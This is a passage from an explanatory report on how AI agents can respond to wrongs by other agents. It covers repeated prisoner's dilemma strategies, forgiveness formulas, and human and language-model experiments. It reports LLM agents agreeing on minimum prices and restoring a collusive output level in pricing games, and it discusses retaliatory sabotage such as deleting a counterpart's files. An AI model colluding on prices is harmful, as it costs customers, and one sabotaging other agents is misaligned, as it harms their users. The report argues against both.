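Making agents more suspicious would have helped against the lying scout, but it would have hurt in another of Anthropic's experiments. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts every member had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups failed because members did not push the facts that only they had,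 or because the others did not believe them. An agent needs to judge each source by its record and by whether anyone can confirm what it reports, rather than distrust all of them more.

### How sure an agent should be

A formal accusation needs more than suspicion, because others may repeat it, as Arslan's auditor did. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for finding the cause of failures in groups of agents, uses rules that would also suit an aggrieved agent. It names an agent only on clear or reasonably strong evidence. Being mentioned near the error is not enough, nor is following a faulty agent's instructions, unless the agent's own action contributed to the failure. The method leaves the name blank if it cannot identify a culprit with confidence.

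Sometimes more than one agent is responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that a failure often has more than one plausible cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns the decisive failure to a checker that missed a still-fixable mistake it was supposed to catch. By that standard, an agent that agreed to review a counterpart's changes and approved them unread should be slow to complain about the result.

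Whether an agent should act on a suspicion depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If it acts against an innocent counterpart, it loses a useful partner and may provoke retaliation, which will seem to confirm the accusation. If it trusts a hostile one, its losses continue. If *F* is the harm from acting against an innocent counterpart and *M* is the harm from failing to act against a hostile one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of hostility is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

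Suppose, using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, that the agent must choose between cooperating permanently and defecting permanently, and ignore errors and any one-off gain from defecting first. Giving up on a friendly counterpart leaves both with 1 point a round instead of 3, so *F* is 2. Continuing to cooperate with a hostile one earns 0 a round instead of 1, so *M* is 1. The threshold is 2/3, or about 67%. After one defection, the probability that the counterpart is hostile is 44%, which is too low to end the relationship. Two defections are enough if the errors are independent, but not in the example where half the errors carried over, where the probability is only 56%.

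Higher stakes lower the threshold for acting. If a hostile counterpart could destroy data worth 6 points a round, *M* would be 6 and the threshold would fall to 25%, so a single defection would justify acting. But an agent can justify almost any overreaction this way by imagining a large enough disaster, so it should compare its options with the mildest step that would prevent the loss. Making a backup doesn't harm an innocent counterpart, and pausing its write access for ten minutes harms it little, so a 44% suspicion can justify either step even when it wouldn't justify a lockout.

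## Choosing how firmly to respond and when to forgive

An agent that has good reason to blame a counterpart still has to decide how strongly to respond and how soon to go back to working with it normally. Game theorists have studied this choice for more than forty years, mostly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their best-known answer is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the counterpart's previous move.

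### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Entrants submitted programs that played the game with the payoffs given earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63, and in the second the players did not know how long a match would last. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which won both tournaments.

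Tit-for-tat won on its average score, by getting most opponents to cooperate while losing little to the rest. It cannot outscore an opponent in a single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent has. In Axelrod's view, it succeeded because it is simple, is never the first to defect, answers a defection at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does, and is not designed to outscore its opponent. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, opponents can also easily recognise and predict it, and their best reply is then to cooperate every time.

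The other entrants also helped tit-for-tat win. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. The entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many had written programs that resembled it or got on well with it. When the researchers added 209 newer strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth, and it was not tit-for-tat. When they instead reversed 1% of moves at random in the original field, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Knight and colleagues consider the test with errors slightly unfair because the entrants had no reason to prepare for them, but agents that share a network and a codebase do have a reason to prepare for errors.

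### What one error does to tit-for-tat

Suppose agents A and B both play tit-for-tat, and a failed save makes A defect by mistake. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each now alternates between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3. Each can truthfully point to a provocation in the round before, so a log that starts a few rounds too late would support either side's complaint.

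A second error may restore mutual cooperation, or it may turn the alternation into mutual defection at 1 point each. In a long game, errors move the pair among the four combinations of moves until all four are equally common. Each player then cooperates half the time and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

This happens at any error rate above zero, although a low rate delays it. With 1% errors, each player still has about a 68% chance of cooperating in round 50, but with 5% errors the chance has fallen to about 50%. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) similarly reports that any error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation among fixed rules that react only to the counterpart's last move.

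### Strategies that recover, and one that does not

Theorists have proposed several strategies that cope better. In the table, players A and B use the same strategy and move simultaneously. They cooperate until A defects once by mistake. Each pair of letters shows A's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | Rule | The mistake and the next three rounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
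| Tit-for-tat | Copy the counterpart's last move | DC, CD, DC, CD | Alternation until another error |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but forgive each defection with a fixed probability, here 1/3 | DC, then CD with probability 2/3, DC with 4/9, CD with 8/27; otherwise CC | Cooperation, after two further defections on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but after defecting by mistake, accept the response without answering it | DC, CD, CC, CC | Cooperation |
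| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect only after two defections in a row | DC, CC, CC, CC | Cooperation |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, change it if it earned 1 or 0 | DC, DD, CC, CC | Cooperation |
| Forgiver | Answer a defection with one defection, then cooperate whatever the counterpart does | DC, CD, DC, CD | Alternation until another error |
| Grim | Cooperate until the counterpart defects, then always defect | DC, CD, DD, DD | Permanent defection |

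Contrite tit-for-tat depends on the agent knowing that it made a mistake. If A cooperated but B misread the move and retaliated, A sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, and the two fall into the same alternation as under ordinary tit-for-tat. When a counterpart unexpectedly stops cooperating, an agent should therefore check its own recent actions and ask what the counterpart thinks the agent did.

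Tit-for-two-tats recovers fastest, but a counterpart that works out the rule can defect every other round without retaliation. With the usual payoffs, the exploiter averages 4 points a round and its victim 1.5. Win-stay lose-shift has a similar weakness. Against a counterpart that always defects, it cooperates every other round, averaging half a point while the defector averages 3, as much as the defector would have earned by cooperating.

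Forgiver looks no better than tit-for-tat in the table because it suits games in which the players take turns. Two agents that pass a document back and forth are taking turns, while two that edit the same files at the same time are playing something like the simultaneous game. If A and B both play Forgiver in the turn-taking game, B answers A's mistake with one defection, and A answers that with one of its own. B has already responded once, so it cooperates, and then A does too. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 26 simple strategies in which the more successful ones spread. When the recipient of help gained three times what the helper gave up, 77% of the populations settled into a cooperative mixture made up mostly of Forgiver. When the recipient gained only twice what the helper gave up, 33% settled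 into a mixture in which Forgiver was the most common strategy, and most of the others ended up playing grim.

Taking turns also stops win-stay lose-shift from correcting errors. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, considered every strategy that depends only on each player's last move. When players take turns and make errors, only strategies that forgive partly at random can sustain full cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation whether players take turns or move simultaneously, so it is a reasonable choice for an agent that cannot tell which kind of game it is in.

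### How much to forgive

For generous tit-for-tat, a standard formula gives the highest probability with which an agent can forgive a defection without inviting exploitation. It uses the temptation payoff *T*, the reward *R*, the punishment *P* and the sucker's payoff *S*:

min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

The first term stops a counterpart from gaining by defecting occasionally. A counterpart that defects once gains *T* − *R* in that round. If the agent forgives with probability *q*, it withholds cooperation in the next round with probability 1 − *q*, and a counterpart that has gone back to cooperating then loses *R* − *S*. The defection brings no net gain as long as the expected loss, (1 − *q*)(*R* − *S*), is at least *T* − *R*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *q* can be at most 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

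The second term covers a counterpart that always defects. It gets *T* when the agent forgives and *P* otherwise, for an average of *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*. This average must not exceed the *R* it could have had by cooperating, so here *q* can be at most (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. The agent must stay within the lower of the two limits, so it can forgive at most one defection in three.

The formula is simpler when cooperating takes *c* from the helper and gives the other player *b*. Both terms then equal 1 − *c*/*b*, the value that *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses for generous tit-for-tat. This limit on forgiveness rises as *b* grows relative to *c*. If reviewing a counterpart's code takes an hour of computing time and saves the counterpart four, the agent can forgive up to three missed reviews in four. If it saves only an hour and a half,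 the limit is one in three.

Wolfe and Plotkin also give a general method for calculating how often such players cooperate. Suppose 5% of moves come out as their opposite. A tit-for-tat player then cooperates with probability 0.95 after a cooperative move and 0.05 after a defection. A generous player that forgives one defection in three has the same probability of cooperating after a cooperative move, but after a defection its probability is 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.35.

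Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities, including errors, that a player cooperates after the other player cooperates or defects, respectively. If two identical players each cooperate in a long-run share *x* of rounds, then *x* = *px* + *q*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*). For tit-for-tat this is 0.05/0.10, or 50%, and for the generous version it is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. A constant defector cooperates only by mistake, in 5% of rounds. Against it, tit-for-tat cooperates 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, and the generous player cooperates 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.95 = 38% of the time. The resulting scores, in points per round, are as follows.

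| | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Earns with a copy of itself | 2.25 | 2.86 |
| Earns against a constant defector | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Constant defector earns against it | 1.33 | 2.45 |

A constant defector does much better against the generous player, but at this level of generosity it still earns fewer points (2.45) than it could earn by playing the generous strategy itself (2.86).

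Both players benefit even if only one is generous. When a generous player meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player at the same error rate, the generous one averages 2.69 points a round and the other 2.86, compared with 2.25 each if neither forgives. By being generous, an agent gains 0.44 points a round against tit-for-tat players and loses 0.30 against constant defectors. If it meets only these two types, generosity raises its average score when at least about 40% of its counterparts play tit-for-tat.

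Too much leniency can destroy cooperation more gradually. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds that simulated populations typically stop cooperating after their members drift into being too lenient. When everyone cooperates, excessive forgiveness does no harm until a defector arrives. Similarly, a developer who sees months of logs without conflict could conclude that an agent's safeguards against exploitation are unnecessary.

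No strategy works if there is too much noise. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated a population with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Strategies that remembered two rounds did best, and cooperation survived error rates of up to about 15% but collapsed above that. Agents whose messages fail that often will gain more from a reliable channel than from a more patient strategy.

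### How people respond to errors

People faced the same problem in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, and successful players did not retaliate for the first defection. The 384 participants played anonymous repeated games for money at Harvard. Each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. In each round, a player could cooperate by giving up 2 points so that the other would receive 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session, or defect by doing nothing.

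In most sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. In some of the sessions with the highest benefit, it reversed one in 16 or none. It told players when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed the other player's.

The researchers measured leniency by how often players kept cooperating after the first defection by a partner who had cooperated until then. They measured forgiveness by how often players who had stopped cooperating with a defector started again. These results are for the highest benefit and come from the last four games of each session.

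| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People became more patient once they knew that a defection might be an error, and many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were somewhat less lenient and forgiving when the error rate was one in eight than when it was one in 16, and they don't settle on an explanation.

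People were also more patient when cooperation was worth more, which is consistent with the generosity formula. With an error rate of one in eight, leniency was below 30% when the benefit was one and a half times the cost, and between 63% and 67% when it was at least twice the cost. Forgiveness rose only at a higher benefit, from 18% at twice the cost to about a third at two and a half or four times the cost.

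To find out which strategies scored well, the researchers estimated how many people used each one, then calculated its expected score against that mix of opponents. The table gives these scores in points per game, for an error rate of one in eight.

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times cost | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
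| Grim, after two bad rounds in a row | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Two defections after two in a row | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |

When the benefit of cooperation was low, constant defection earned the most. In the other three columns, the best strategy that people used was always a lenient one. Tit-for-tat came close behind, presumably because a feud has little time to do damage in eight rounds. Grim, which ends cooperation for good after one defection, did much worse. At the highest benefit, a version that waited for three bad rounds in a row earned 29.23 points, over five more than ordinary grim and almost as many as tit-for-two-tats. In games this short, most of the gain came from patience at the start and reconciliation added little, though reconciliation would probably matter more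 between agents that work together for hundreds of rounds.

Leniency could be exploited. When the benefit of cooperating was at least twice the cost, the best cooperative strategy earned 0.2% to 5.3% less than a player could have earned by defecting in the first round and then playing a lenient strategy. Hardly anybody tried this, but a learning agent that plays thousands of games might well discover it. About 23% of people always defected even at the highest benefit, where doing so earned the least. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who expect defection and never try cooperating have no chance to learn that they are wrong.

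In 2016, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues as part of a project on the reliability of laboratory economics. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### Withdrawing help and inflicting harm

In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, a player who defected withheld a benefit but took nothing the other player already had. Responding with tit-for-tat in that setting meant withholding a benefit in return. A coding agent can do the same by declining to review a counterpart's changes until the counterpart does its share again. Deleting the counterpart's files or planting faults in its code matches neither move in the game, so the success of tit-for-tat doesn't justify sabotage.

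Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), tested what happens when players can also pay to harm each other. Their 104 participants played repeated games in which each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit so that the other received 2 or 3. A player who defected took 1 unit from the other, rather than just withholding help. Some participants had a third option, costly punishment, in which they paid 1 unit to make the other lose 4.

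The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of decisions when the benefit was 2 units, and from 43% to 60% when it was 3. It did not significantly change average earnings, because the punishments cancelled out the gains from the extra cooperation. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the games with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished. High earners usually responded to defection by defecting, while low earners responded by punishing. One pair who punished each other repeatedly ended a six-round game with losses of 20 and 14 units.

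The link between punishing and losing is a correlation, so some punishers may have lost because they met worse partners. Dreber and colleagues addressed this by comparing how people responded when a partner defected, and the pattern remained. *When Punishment Pays* raises a more basic objection. Players in this experiment had to give up a chance to cooperate in order to punish. They also played in pairs, where tit-for-tat is enough to sustain cooperation and punishment adds little. In a larger group, punishment can single out the culprit, whereas withdrawal hurts everyone who depends on the player who withdraws. If an agent stops maintaining a shared test suite because one of five colleagues broke a deal, it also harms the other four.

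*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) removed part of that objection by letting players punish in a separate step after each round. The 120 participants still played in pairs, for up to 50 rounds, and could also sit out a round. Punishment did not increase cooperation in any version. Cooperation depended instead on whether the partner was cooperating. Players who had just defected switched to cooperation 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated in that round, and 10% if the partner had defected too.

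Sitting out a round also seemed to make a defecting partner less likely to return to cooperation. Withdrawal therefore limits an agent's losses but may not restore cooperation. The agent can reduce this risk by withdrawing only the help connected with the grievance, saying what the partner must do to get it back, and cooperating again at the first sign of improvement.

Withdrawing cooperation can still put pressure on a counterpart. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment that matched people with programs that either demanded an unfair share of the gains or played generously. The extortionate programs outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. This refusal reduced people's own earnings, but it reduced the programs'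 earnings more.

There is also a serious case for punishment. The rise in cooperation in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues suggests that the possibility of punishment changes behaviour. They accept that it might also raise earnings in longer games, and *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* cites evidence that it can do so in groups over many rounds. According to *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, people who otherwise try to live off others' contributions pay more into a common pool when threatened with punishment. An agent cannot make such a threat credibly if everybody knows it will never punish.

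These benefits depend on who punishes. Bone and colleagues cite evidence that the long-run gains can become losses when the punished player can hit back, and they expect punishment to work best when a legitimate authority or several group members together impose it. An agent that punishes a counterpart over its own grievance is judging its own case, often on incomplete evidence, and the counterpart can usually retaliate. A platform that suspends an account under published rules is much better placed to punish. The agent can still maintain a credible threat without imposing the punishment itself, by withdrawing its help and reporting the breach to whoever runs the platform.

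In software, it is sometimes hard to tell withdrawal from punishment. If an agent lets a counterpart use its test server, ending that permission is withdrawal. Removing the counterpart's account from a machine they both depend on is not withdrawal, because it takes away something the counterpart already has. A refusal can also break a promise. If an agent has agreed to deliver data by noon, the counterpart's rudeness alone does not justify withholding it.

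### Where the model breaks down

The advice to wait, withdraw briefly and forgive assumes two players of similar strength who will keep meeting, can recognise each other and can recover from any single loss. For AI agents, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

When power is unequal, a weak agent's withdrawal may hurt a strong counterpart very little. Suppose the counterpart gains 2 points by defecting but loses only 1 point, rather than 3, when the agent withholds cooperation for a round, because the counterpart can easily find another partner. The first term of the generosity formula becomes 1 − 2/1 = −1, so even an agent that never forgives cannot deter the counterpart by withdrawing for a single round. The agent needs either to withdraw for longer or to get outside help.

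Punishment by a strong player can provoke retaliation and reduce cooperation. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, strong players could make a partner lose 4 units for each unit they spent, and weak players only 1. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, but players punished by a strong one retaliated against a cooperating partner more than a fifth of the time. When both players were strong, punishing a partner who had defected against a cooperator cut that partner's chance of cooperating next from 71% to 22%. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may see punishment as illegitimate when it also leaves the punisher ahead. An agent with administrator rights has a similar advantage over an agent without them, so it should be slower to use it.

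Leniency is harder to justify when harm is irreversible. An agent playing tit-for-two-tats accepts one loss to find out whether a second will follow, which makes sense when the loss is 3 points and later rounds can make up for it. If the first defection destroys the only copy of a database, neither cooperation nor retaliation can bring it back, so the agent needs protection beforehand, such as backups and narrow permissions. The agent should also avoid irreversible retaliation, such as destroying the other agent's files, because it could not undo the damage if its grievance turned out to be a mistake.

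A probable ending weakens the threat of withdrawal, as a known last round does. If the game continues with probability *w* after each round, a defector faces a response only with that probability, so the first limit on forgiveness falls to 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*w*(*R* − *S*)). With the usual payoffs and a 90% chance of another round, the agent can forgive about 26% of defections instead of 33%. At a two-thirds chance, it can forgive none, and below that even strict tit-for-tat no longer deters defection. Grim still works down to a 50% chance, as shown earlier, but one error ends cooperation permanently. Agents that expect to part soon can divide a job into small instalments, so that neither gains much by cheating on any one.

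Some counterparts fail repeatedly without meaning any harm. *The Condition for Generous Trust* (Obayashi, Inagaki and Takikawa, 2016) models a client who sees only whether a job succeeded, not whether a failure came from bad faith or incompetence. With the payoffs in the model, cooperation was impossible if an honest contractor succeeded less than 47% of the time. Above that level, forgiveness could be worthwhile, but a client who forgave everything could survive only if it was possible for clients to leave after two failures in a row. An agent can reasonably stop relying on an incompetent counterpart without accusing it of anything.

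Obayashi and colleagues also distinguish generosity towards strangers from generosity towards established partners, which matters when counterparts can easily escape withdrawal by changing their identities. In that case, the agent should reserve forgiveness for counterparts with a history they would not want to lose, and start strangers on tasks whose failure would do little harm.

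## What language-model agents do after being wronged in games

Most language models answer a defection by defecting in the next round, as tit-for-tat does. They differ much more in how readily they cooperate to begin with. Few experiments have looked at what a model does once the other side starts cooperating again.

### Retaliation by GPT-4 and its successors

In an early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round. The people in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues also became more patient when they knew a defection might be an error.

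Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, told GPT-4 either to care about fairness or to be selfish. Two fair players almost always cooperated. But after a fair player cooperated and its partner defected, the fair player cooperated in the next round only about 2% of the time.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of newer models, covering 25 models from seven developers. Ten of its 38 games set cooperation against self-interest, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Games typically lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the number in advance. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the programs, once in each pairing. The table shows how often some of the models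 cooperated, in percent.

| Model | Overall | After the other side cooperated | After the other side defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
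| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso calls the last column the forgiveness rate and describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that play something like grim, but the data do not support that description. A tit-for-tat player would score zero in the last column and still cooperate again as soon as its opponent did. A grim player would keep defecting after its opponent had returned to cooperation, which would lower its score in the middle column, where Gemini 3 Flash scores 83.6%. To tell the two strategies apart, a researcher would have to look only at opponents that defected and then went back to cooperating.

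Claude Opus 4.6 seems to retaliate for the first defection. It cooperated in every first round and in 71% of second rounds. Three of the 13 programs in the prisoner's dilemma open with a defection and another moves at random, so a model that always retaliated for a first defection would cooperate about this often in the second round. But we can't conclude from these figures that models are less patient than people, because the figures include rounds against programs that always defect, when cooperating only loses points. Fudenberg and colleagues measured people's leniency towards partners who had cooperated until then.

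Retaliating for almost every defection would still reduce cooperation between agents that sometimes make errors. If two players followed Opus 4.6's rates indefinitely, the formula used earlier for generous tit-for-tat implies that each would eventually cooperate in 0.045/(1 − 0.928 + 0.045), or about 38%, of rounds. If they instead cooperated after one defection in three, the most that the usual payoffs allow, they would cooperate in 82% of rounds. These figures are only illustrative, because Affonso's rates average over different games and include the last round, when some models stop cooperating.

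Unusually, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its counterpart defected than after its counterpart cooperated. A counterpart that noticed this could get more help from it by defecting.

A player wronged in the last round has no chance to respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not be reasoning backwards from the last round. An agent that doesn't know which kind of model it is playing cannot reliably predict the tenth round from nine cooperative ones.

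A model update can also change how an agent reacts. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. All these models are older than today's strongest, and because the two trends run in opposite directions, they give little basis for predicting how current models would play.

### Recognising a model's strategy

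In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the strategy behind a model's moves. They trained a classifier on games between programs that always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or played win-stay lose-shift. When they deliberately introduced errors into 5% of moves, the classifier identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time. They then applied it to games played by four older models and kept only classifications with at least 90% confidence.

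Win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often looked like a player that always cooperates (31.7%), and Mistral Large was spread fairly evenly over all four strategies. After a betrayal, a player that always cooperates keeps cooperating, while a win-stay lose-shift player defects in return and then tries cooperating again after a round of mutual defection.

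However, these percentages are weak evidence of how a model would react to a wrong. If neither side defects, three of the four strategies produce the same moves. Huynh and colleagues counted a game under every strategy that fitted it, so some of the apparent win-stay lose-shift players may never have faced a defection. The four strategies also did not include grim, which GPT-4 had seemed to play.

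### What errors do to models' strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) added errors to the prisoner's dilemma. Four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. In half the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players in which the more successful attitudes spread until one took over completely. Some populations began with four players of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind. The table gives the percentage of 500 simulations in which the aggressive attitude took over, for models given a plain request for strategies. The last row gives the percentage expected if success had no effect on which attitudes spread.

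| Model | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Errors helped the aggressive strategies every time and removed most of the cooperative strategies' advantage, presumably because many cooperative strategies retaliated for accidents. Aggression still did not become the better policy, since all the figures with errors are below the chance level.

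Zúñiga Bolívar also had each model criticise and rewrite its own strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised aggressive takeovers from 2% to 23% in the equal population without errors. Zúñiga Bolívar treats this as a warning that self-criticism can make aggression more effective, but the aggressive strategies seem to have done better largely by becoming less aggressive. Before the rewriting, Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, and afterwards the gap was 16 percentage points. The rewritten aggressive strategies also averaged 2.43 points a round against one another, not far from the 3 points of full cooperation.

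In this study the models set out in advance what a player should do after a defection, but an agent in the middle of a game might not follow its own advice. Each model wrote only one set of strategies, and the models might have ranked differently with a second set.

### A single betrayal, move by move

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, staged a betrayal and recorded the response. Two agents running Google's Gemini Pro acted as competing firms and chose how much to produce in each round. Each unit earned 15 minus the two firms' total output, so a firm that produced *x* while its rival produced *y* made a profit of *x*(15 − *x* − *y*).

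If each firm maximises its own profit given what the other does, both produce 5 units. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75, and the agents reached that level by round 5 through gradual concessions. In round 6 the researchers made one firm produce 5.625, the most profitable response to a rival that stays at 3.75. The other firm's agent raised its output to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

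| Stage | Betrayer's output | Agent's output | Betrayer's profit | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal and reply | 5.625 | 5 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Betrayer backs down | 2.5 | 3.75 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

The reply was firm but limited. If the agent had stayed at 3.75, the betrayer would have earned 31.6, more than it earned by cooperating. By raising its output to 5.0, the agent pushed the betrayer's profit below the cooperative level. This was very slightly harsher than self-interest required, since producing 4.69 would have earned the agent about 0.1 more and the betrayer about 1.8 more. When the betrayer backed down, the agent could have produced 6.25 and made 39.1, but it went back to its share of the old arrangement.

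This looks like proportionate tit-for-tat rather than a grudge, although the model was apparently Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Affonso describes as a grudge-holder. But the test is a single sequence, and Yao and colleagues do not report how often they repeated it. The betrayer also cut its output well below the cooperative level, in effect compensating the agent, so it is unknown whether simply returning to 3.75 would have been enough. The agent's prompt may also have suggested the retaliation. In a companion game about sharing a resource, the prompt for cooperative play told agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them.

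The cooperation that the agent restored would also be bad for the firms' customers. On the standard reading, in which the price falls by 1 for every extra unit sold and production costs nothing, customers get 7.5 units at a price of 7.5 instead of 10 units at a price of 5. The two firms together gain 6.25, and their customers lose about 21.9. Economists would call this outcome collusion, but Yao and colleagues, who count only the firms' profits, call it the social optimum.

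Anthropic found similar behaviour in a pricing game with three to eight agents. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. An agent whose partner undercuts such an agreement may well believe that the partner has wronged it, but it should drop that grievance. A developer who rewards agents for restoring cooperation after every betrayal may be training them to maintain a cartel.

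### Punishment in groups

Researchers usually study punishment in groups with a public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens. A player who contributes a token therefore loses a net 0.6 tokens, while the group receives 1.6 in total. Each player does best by giving nothing while the others give.

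People contribute far more when they can pay to punish one another. In the human results cited in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. But Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in 16 places around the world and found that in some of them, people punished high contributors about as much as low ones. In some places this cancelled the benefit. One likely motive is revenge, because free riders who have lost tokens can guess that the generous players punished them.

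In another experiment, published in 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let people punish whoever had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment. An agent that punishes a counterpart on a shared platform usually risks retaliation too, because the counterpart can see who did it and respond.

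Teo ran the four-player game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Punishing cost an agent 1 token and took 3 from its target, which did not learn who had punished it. The option to punish did not raise final contributions at any size, and in most cases lowered them by about 2 tokens. At three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), agents that gave more were punished more. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, instead punished low contributors more, as people in many places do.

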